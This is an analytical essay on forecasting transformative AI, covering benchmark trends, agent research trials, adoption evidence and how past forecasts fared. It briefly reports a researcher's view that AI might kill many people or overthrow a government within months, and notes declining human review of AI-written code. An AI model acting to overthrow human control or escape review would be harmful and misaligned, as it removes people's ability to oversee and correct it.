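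A deliberate slowdown can also end suddenly, unlike a shortage of chips. If new chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a two-year pause, companies would be adding compute about six times as fast at the end as at the beginning. They could then train much larger models almost at once and recover part of the lost time. But the delay would last longer if investors stopped buying chips because nobody could use them for training.

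Conditional forecasts become hard to score once small slowdowns are common. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Taken literally, Anthropic's six-week slowdown already breaks that condition, so the forecast could never be counted as wrong. It would be fairer to add the length of any pauses to the predicted date. If the milestone still hasn't been reached long after the adjusted date, a few weeks of delay can't explain the error.

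## From test results to changes in work and the economy

Suppose that nothing slows the trend down and that agents can soon complete test tasks that would take a person a year. A forecaster who concludes that AI will then transform the economy relies on at least three premises:

- Real jobs resemble the test tasks closely enough that an AI which can do the tasks can do most of the jobs.
- AI doesn't lack some ability that jobs require and the tests leave out.
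- Once AI can do the work, companies soon use it widely, and people want what it produces.

A forecast of automated AI research can rest on weaker assumptions than a forecast of economy-wide change, because AI would have to do only one kind of work at a few companies.

### Why tasks that are cheap to check come first

In his spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes messier work from software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. A typical task of the second kind is copying the behaviour of an existing program. An agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. It will make some poor decisions, but the tests expose most of the resulting problems. Such checks therefore help both during training and while the agent works, and Greenblatt admits that he had not properly allowed for both benefits.

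He estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if the tasks also needed no new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's. By these estimates, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite, would have one of about six working weeks on easily checked software tasks and four to six hours on a company's ordinary work.

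Comparing OpenAI's October results with the longest time horizon METR had measured suggests that the gap between METR's tasks and company work is closer to a factor of seven. However, OpenAI and METR may not have timed people in comparable ways.

Greenblatt also set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code quality was low. He then gave a similar set-up the AI research task of improving something that experts had already optimised. The agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

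Most AI research is closer to the second kind of task. Agents can easily check their work when they speed up an exactly specified experiment or build a tool for internal use. But many experiments are expensive to run, and others take judgement to design and interpret. Greenblatt therefore expected excellent performance on easily checked tasks to speed up research only moderately before something else held it back. He added, however, that much of today's progress comes from fairly unimaginative research. If so, agents with slightly better taste could do months of it by themselves while people supplied the ideas.

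### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on work that no program can score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

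The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

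The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned the ideas that failed these weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work, although it had more than four days left. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

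GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, attempted one of the same projects and failed for similar reasons. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, so the two systems mismanaged resources in opposite ways.

Rejection alone would mean little, because reviewing at NeurIPS is inconsistent. In an experiment with two sets of reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. The low scores and detailed objections are better evidence. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Some of the researchers are also well-known sceptics of runaway self-improvement, as they acknowledge. Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of Claude Fable 5, so the researchers could not test the company's strongest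 model. METR's November tests included newer models, and judgement was again the models' weak point.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore have good evidence that agents could not replace researchers in the summer of 2026. They have much weaker evidence about how much agents can speed up researchers' work. A person who checked in once a day could have told the agent to use real data. Greenblatt expected large gains from 15 minutes of such advice, though he found agents only moderately good at following it.

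If AI can recognise bad research, as the reviewers' verdicts suggest, companies could close the gap by training agents to produce papers that AI reviewers don't reject. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Whether language models lack something essential

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, has argued that agents need about a decade of further work. One of his main reasons is that they don't learn from experience. A new employee who makes a mistake can avoid repeating it the next day, and after a year knows things about the company that nobody has written down. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can carry lessons from one task to the next only through notes that it or its users write.

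Taking notes is a limited substitute for learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, could write down the lessons from each round of a complex board game but still had not improved after 30 rounds. In Kirgis and colleagues' own work, agents acknowledged instructions at the start of the week and ignored them later.

However, the written guide behind the Bun rewrite shows how much agents can do with notes when the necessary knowledge is explicit. Companies also release new models every few months and can train them on what earlier ones got wrong. Agents' inability to learn like employees probably matters most in long jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge. Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in October 2025, before the agents that changed many programmers' minds. In 2026 he released Autoresearch, a system in which an agent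 repeatedly modifies the training code of a small model, so he evidently doesn't think research has to wait until agents can learn like employees.

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, makes a more radical objection. In September 2026 he still held that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan.

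Results have overtaken one of his older arguments. A language model writes one token at a time, so if each token has a chance *e* of introducing a fatal error, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

Agents now finish much longer projects than their error rates alone would suggest, because they notice many of their errors and go back to fix them. An agent's chance of success therefore depends only on the errors it can't detect or undo. At one such error per million tokens, an answer of ten million tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

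LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In METR's tests, even operating a computer by sight was much harder for models than software work. This weakness matters a great deal for a forecast that includes factories and laboratories, but less for a Superhuman AI Researcher, who could do nearly everything in text and code. If human-level AI does need a new design, the date depends on how soon somebody finds one, and the agents LeCun considers a dead end might help with the search.

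Marcus objects that generative AI is unreliable, and in September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was badly wrong as a forecast of what models would be able to do, but his complaint about unpredictable mistakes has more support.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes measurements of AI agents' reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). They cover whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes in their surroundings, recognize when they have failed, and avoid disasters when they fail. Over about two years of releases from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

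He points out that a success rate of 70% can describe two very different agents. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. The other may fail at any task, and he considers it fairly useless for automation. But the second agent can still be useful if its results are easy to check. If it fails independently each time and an easy test identifies correct results, three attempts will produce at least one correct result 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Retrying wouldn't help the first agent, which always fails at the same tasks. Without an easy test, users can't tell which of the second agent's results to trust.

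Unreliability therefore does the most harm where results are hard to check, which is also where agents are least capable. So Marcus's objection overlaps a good deal with the one about messy tasks, and forecasters who push back their dates for both reasons may be counting some failures twice.

*It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* quotes Karpathy as saying that each additional "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work, so going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was. In his five years at Tesla, the company achieved two or three nines. This is a good reason to expect a long wait for reliable enough systems wherever errors are dangerous. But a failed experiment in AI research usually wastes only time and compute, so researchers can use agents that would be too unreliable for driving a car.

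### From more code to finished products

Programmers adopted agents early and leave detailed records, so software provides the best evidence on whether AI's ability turns into output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones, but software releases rose by only 30%. The study also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

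Their explanation is that people still do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that the two must always be combined in fixed proportions, so AI can replace very little of the human work. As an illustration, suppose that coding and human work start at 1 and count equally:

output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

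The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If coding rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%, compared with 26% if coding became unlimited. On these assumptions, agents have already produced nearly all the gains possible from faster coding, and further gains require AI to take over decisions, reviews and testing as well.

Code review is an obvious place for work to pile up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that had set its developers a "2x" target. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to as much as 2.09 times their earlier level. That increase alone is weak evidence of more work getting done, since developers under such a target can split one change into several. The study also checked for declining quality. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points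 more often than after other changes, but they also added new features 4.8 points more often. After further adjustments, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Developers were busier but apparently didn't spend a larger share of their effort on repairs, though the study could link changes to later fixes only roughly.

AI developers may be coping partly by reviewing less code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from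 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Skipping reviews removes a delay, so output could start to catch up with coding, but there would be more code that nobody understands.

The estimated average effect across all programmers is much smaller than Demirer's. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The data were published in January, so they don't cover agents released since.

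Figures for the wider economy are modest too. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months during 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to be using it, although adoption often speeds up before it levels off. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

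The flat share is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that already reported a small effect would still count only once if that effect had grown tenfold, and competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers before they show up as profit. The leading AI companies' revenue has also been tripling every year, which would be unlikely if customers got nothing from AI. Even so, none of these surveys shows economic change close to the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

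### Decades of adaptation

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can still have large effects, and in his July 2026 keynote Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He divides the route to such an effect into four stages: models improve, companies build products on them, the first users learn what works, and finally whole organisations adapt. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software.

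His main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory the same, which did not work well. The benefits came from putting power wherever a machine needed it and arranging the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years, because factories also had to change how they hired and trained people, and governments had to write new labour laws.

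In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, each roughly a third of the job. AI has mainly shortened the building stage, and he thinks the other two have expanded to fill the time saved. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) conclude that the evidence already refutes the idea that AI will trigger mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of capability. They expect most other professions to change more slowly because software has very few regulatory barriers.

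That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Engineers kept their jobs while AI did a third of the work, but that doesn't show what employers will do if AI can also decide and deliver. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, made a related objection that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need far less human judgement. Such companies would have no established practices to change, though they would still need customers, permits and insurance. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* also identifies a limit to the historical comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines did that as well.

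The most direct reply to the argument from slow adoption is that automated AI research doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a new model internally before it has any customers, and its staff know how to build the tools they need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, and soon afterwards used agents that wrote entire files. This change in how they worked took two or three years instead of 40. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled suggests that the change also affected results.

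Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He thinks AI could soon make large improvements to its own speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but he denies that this would automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds other obstacles, including court cases, compliance, old computer systems and political opposition, and argues that people dismiss them too quickly by pointing to competitive pressure.

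So slow adoption is a weak objection to forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but a strong one to forecasts of a transformed economy by 2030. Its strength in the second case depends on how much of the delay better AI could remove. If an industry needed 12 years to redesign its software, procedures and products, and another 8 for trials, construction and legal approval, it would take 20 years to adapt. If AI made the redesign ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the total would fall to just over 9 years. That is much faster than electrification, but still well beyond a five-year forecast. Shortening the remaining 8 years would require robots, new laws or a willingness to skip safeguards.

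The two sides are also forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI systems will have certain capabilities, which is also what Karnofsky's clause about jobs describes. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast when work will be reorganised, which fits Karnofsky's rough definition. Both sides could be right if the capabilities arrive in 2027 and the reorganisation happens in the 2040s.

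Narayanan agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, if they mean AI that can transform the economy. He believes existing models would do so over a couple of decades even if they never improved. The models of 2026 might therefore count as transformative AI under the rough definition, but nobody could confirm this until long after today's five-year forecasts had expired.

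## How forecasters' estimates differ and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters who have read much the same evidence give dates for the decisive milestones that differ by more than twenty years. Most of those dates are too far off to check. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenue and the pace of research, and many of those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

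### The main estimates in early December 2026

Some of the dates come from AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic also expected "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Other dates come from larger groups: the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, people who have published at leading AI conferences (surveyed by the research project AI Impacts), and users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

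| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Estimate | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 | Assumes it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | Median 2047 | Same |
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Assumes no major disruption to science |
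| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Pools users' forecasts |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Pools users' forecasts |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | Mostly leaves out aggressive policy |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
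| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | A range across the team |
| Zvi | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50% for 2027 | A personal judgement, without a model |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Gives no probability |
| Heads of three AI companies | By April 2025 | AGI | By about 2030 | Each has his own definition |

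Only the November rows take account of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so part of the gap between them and the other rows comes from when people answered. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones quotes both but reports that most people in their circle still expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

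### What pooling opinions does to a date

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes experts and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute reports medians for both groups, which prevents a few extreme answers from dominating the result but also hides them. If three panellists gave AGI by 2031 chances of 60%, 10% and 5%, the median would be 10% and the average 25%. Readers would draw quite different conclusions about the next five years from those two numbers.

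A summary can remove more of the detail. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to how the institute publicised a survey question about when AI would match superforecasters at their own work. It complained that the full report differed greatly from the accompanying blog post. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in how people answer that question, but its complaint is a good reason to read a panel's exact question and the spread of its answers before quoting its median.

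AI Impacts' respondents know the technology, but publishing machine learning papers doesn't give them practice at forecasting. Their dates for all tasks and for all occupations are 69 years apart, a larger gap than any between the groups in the table. Selection could also bias such a survey in either direction. Researchers who think a lot about AGI may be more willing to respond, while those at the leading companies, who see unreleased models, may be too busy.

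Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts and awards points for accuracy, but a user who is wrong about 2032 won't lose points for years. Users choose which questions to answer, so the AI questions probably attract people who already take early dates seriously. To count as the "first general AI system", an AI must be able to assemble a model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware, so the forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the conditions for settling questions on such sites often cause forecasters to make mistakes.

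The individual forecasters in the table are less independent than they look. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her November modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in an earlier post. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. People who read each other's drafts catch mistakes but also come to share assumptions, so four similar dates from this group are much weaker evidence than four from strangers. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to make forecasting it their job, which biases the published forecasts towards early dates. Academics and officials may have an incentive to give later dates, since an early date that fails can be more embarrassing than a late one.

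Company leaders see evidence that nobody else does, but they also need investors, customers and staff to believe in rapid progress. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon. It reasons that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder (AC) could arrive by 2029, that would be a fairly good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be some evidence for it. That evidence is weak, because in a field this large somebody would probably hold that view anyway.

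### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts made mostly in 2025 with what had happened since. The forecasts came from the institute's panel (which he had joined in August 2025), a survey of AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario and his own earlier writing. For his formal forecasts, he checked whether the result fell inside the range he had given. He judged the informal ones by whether they seemed on track.

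| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
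| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his ranges. The other two, on the mathematics and programming tests, were much too low, even though he had been more optimistic than most. The only forecast of his that may have been too high was a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

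Todd blames much of his error on uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also been inclined to assume that progress adds the same number of points to every score, when progress that takes one score from 2% to 4% would take another from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate that proof, but by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected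 a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

### How much the choice of questions matters

The misses in Todd's table are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat their forecasts in mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the five misses may reflect little more than one mistake about the trend. Over an 18-month period with a slowdown, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The tests are also in the fields where automatic checks make training most effective.

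The cautious forecasters were right about GDP and employment, the questions closest to transformation. Todd, like most others, had expected no large effects on either by now, and there have been none. A scorecard that gave these questions as much weight as the benchmarks would support a different conclusion, that people underestimated what AI would be able to do but judged its economic effect about right.

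Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a different set of forecasts, made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year, and finds most of them fairly accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60%. Epoch first reported a best score of 66.3% and called the forecast close, but later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

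These results suggest that some forecasters did see the progress coming. Epoch's respondents correctly predicted a FrontierMath score for December 2025 that was higher than the one Todd predicted months later for December 2026. They may have been lucky, or given more weight than Todd did to the 24% reported for OpenAI's o3. But where Epoch's respondents missed by a wide margin, they too had underestimated what models would achieve.

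The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias over a longer period. It ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022, and 38 of the questions have since been settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

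This bias is a reason to move the panel's median of 2050 earlier, but these scores alone aren't enough to determine by how much. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores more than the experts did, yet their median for AGI is three years earlier. A forecaster's error about test scores evidently doesn't translate directly into an error about when AGI will arrive, perhaps because the two groups disagree about how much work remains after AI has passed the tests.

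### What company leaders predicted

In his comparison, Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

A prediction by Dario Amodei shows both the strength and the weakness of this rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, while Alphabet's figure for new code at Google was about half. The prediction missed its own deadline, but at Anthropic it was close to coming true within Todd's 18 months. It was still a long way off at Google, where it should also have held because Amodei was talking about code in general.

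The rule is also much less useful for longer forecasts. If company leaders are usually about a year late, something they expect in five years will take about six. If they take up to three times as long as they expect, it could take 15. Promises about the next six months fit both readings equally well, since both allow about 18 months.

A longer-range prediction from Anthropic is about to be tested. The company expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He thought the company deserved some credit for committing to a date, but wished it had defined the milestone better and made predictions for the years in between. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but OpenAI's agents were still well short of that level in October, when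 they failed more than half of OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind four times

The *AI 2027* project has revised its forecasts more often than most, and in opposite directions. The table gives the medians of two of its forecasters. The milestones vary because the project changed which one it emphasised. An "intelligence explosion" here means the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

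| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | – |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR around the end of 2028 | SAR in about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, though 2027 remained his most likely year. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Critics have sometimes treated the year in the scenario's title as a median that the team later abandoned. *Introducing AI 2027* also suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's description of itself as the team's "best guess". In November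 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining the difference.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) moved the team's modelled forecast three to five years later, but the forecasters' own expectations changed less. Kokotajlo's seems to have moved by perhaps two years, because he had never fully relied on the model.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because METR's new data and newly tested models supported a faster trend. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years and 10.7 short of one. By a rough calculation that assumes steady doublings, the faster trend, based mainly on new measurements, brings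 the date of an AC forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement, a change of opinion, brings it forward by another six.

Roughly three quarters of the change came from measurements and the rest from a judgement about one AI model. The project's actual forecasting model includes accelerating growth, which makes both effects smaller, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half. The change looks like a reasonable response to evidence, but the judgement is harder to defend because outsiders cannot check how impressive an AI model must be before the requirement should fall by two thirds.

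### Grading reality against the scenario

The project also estimates how quickly the world is moving through the events of *AI 2027*. In April 2026, it put the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. By October, Todd had reported a range of 70–90%, based on the project's August update.

Dividing the time an event took in the scenario by the pace turns such a grade into a date. The scenario has AI reaching superhuman coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 23 / 0.65, or about 35 months, which gives March 2028. At 75%, the date would be around the end of October 2027. If the scenario really was an 80th-percentile outcome, progress was likely to be slower, so a grade below 100% doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

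But the single percentage averages very different results. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Test scores and data centres were somewhat behind schedule. Uplift was far behind in the spring, when the project estimated that it had reached only 17% of the level predicted for that point. In November, however, the team concluded from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

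Both assessments could be right, because uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities and agents improved a great deal over the summer. But if a quantity goes from far behind to well ahead within about half a year, either it is changing very quickly or it is very hard to measure. Naam found that what OpenAI's agents could do reliably grew slowly, which makes the second explanation more likely.

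### Greenblatt's change of direction

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. That August, after the release of GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%. He explained in a post for Redwood Research that he had thought reinforcement learning and larger training runs might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but progress, though fast, had involved no very large jumps.

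Much of his argument depended on when AI would be able to do month-long tasks. He gave it only about a 25% chance of reaching 80% success on them by the start of 2028, because the length of task AI can complete at that success rate would have to double every 96 days. He then expected a substantial further delay, probably more than a year, before AI could automate all research engineering.

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. If it had doubled every 96 days, it would have reached about 2 hours 25 minutes by early April 2026. Todd reports that AI reached three hours that month, slightly ahead of the path Greenblatt had thought unlikely. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is inexact, and eight months of a trend are weak evidence of whether it will last until 2028. Still, by spring Greenblatt had good reason to reverse his revision. He had also seen agents do months of easily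 checked software work, and he raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to perhaps 26%.

If METR's November report on Anthropic is right, he then underestimated progress again.

### Responsive or unstable

A forecaster who returns to 26% after starting at 25% may seem to have learned nothing. Yet a good forecast should move whenever surprising news arrives, and surprises can come from either side. There is even a rule for how much movement to expect. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to:

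*p* × (1 − *p*)

If an ideal forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their later changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the question is settled. This is because the probability must eventually reach 0 or 1, and the forecaster can't predict which way the next revision will go. For Greenblatt's initial 25%, the expected total is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. His fall to 15% and rise to 26% contribute 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.02. That is only about an eighth of the expected total, so his changes are not large enough to suggest overreaction.

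The same change in a forecast looks larger when it is reported as a shift in the median date. On Greenblatt's curve for AI R&D parity, each year between 2028 and 2031 adds only about nine percentage points of probability, so a ten-point revision moves the median by roughly a year. Readers who follow only the headline dates will therefore think that forecasters are changing their minds more than they are.

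AI Futures' record is less reassuring. Some of its revisions only corrected its own mistakes and did not reflect new evidence about AI. In November, the team accepted an acceleration to which its model had given less than a 4% chance. This suggests that the model's distributions were too narrow, because the forecast was of its central quantity and looked less than three months ahead, although events this unlikely do sometimes happen.

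Lifland then made his median for a SAR about three years earlier, and METR's report was the largest single reason. If METR or another group finds that the acceleration was smaller, he should move the date most of the way back. His estimate is therefore much less settled than "2027" suggests, but that is no reason to trust a later date more.

Zvi has the opposite complaint. He thinks many of the November revisions were needed only because forecasters hadn't taken seriously what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own progress. This is a serious charge, because revisions that an informed outsider could have predicted are a sign of bias. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated benchmark results, which lends the charge some support. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, and waiting for METR to see the private figures was a sensible way to find out whether they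 had.

### From predicting benchmarks to predicting transformation

Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not transfer to forecasts of transformative AI. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less typical ones. One of his examples is a conditional question about how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Human forecasters may also do worse on less typical questions. Most AI timelines are conditional, and a superforecaster's record comes largely from questions that resembled earlier events and were settled within a year or two.

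Benchmark scores sometimes predict how well models will do on other work. Mathematics is the best example, because models that mastered difficult problems with known answers went on to solve open ones within months, but in both cases a mathematician or a program can check the proof. Agents' performance on work inside an AI company is more uneven. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A forecaster could have predicted every public benchmark score exactly without knowing which of these success rates would be low.

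None of these forecasters has a record of predicting transformation itself, because it hasn't happened while they were forecasting. Their success at predicting benchmark results mainly supports the early steps of a forecast, about how AI will perform on tests. It gives much less support to the later steps, about whether AI can run research without people and how quickly the economy would change.

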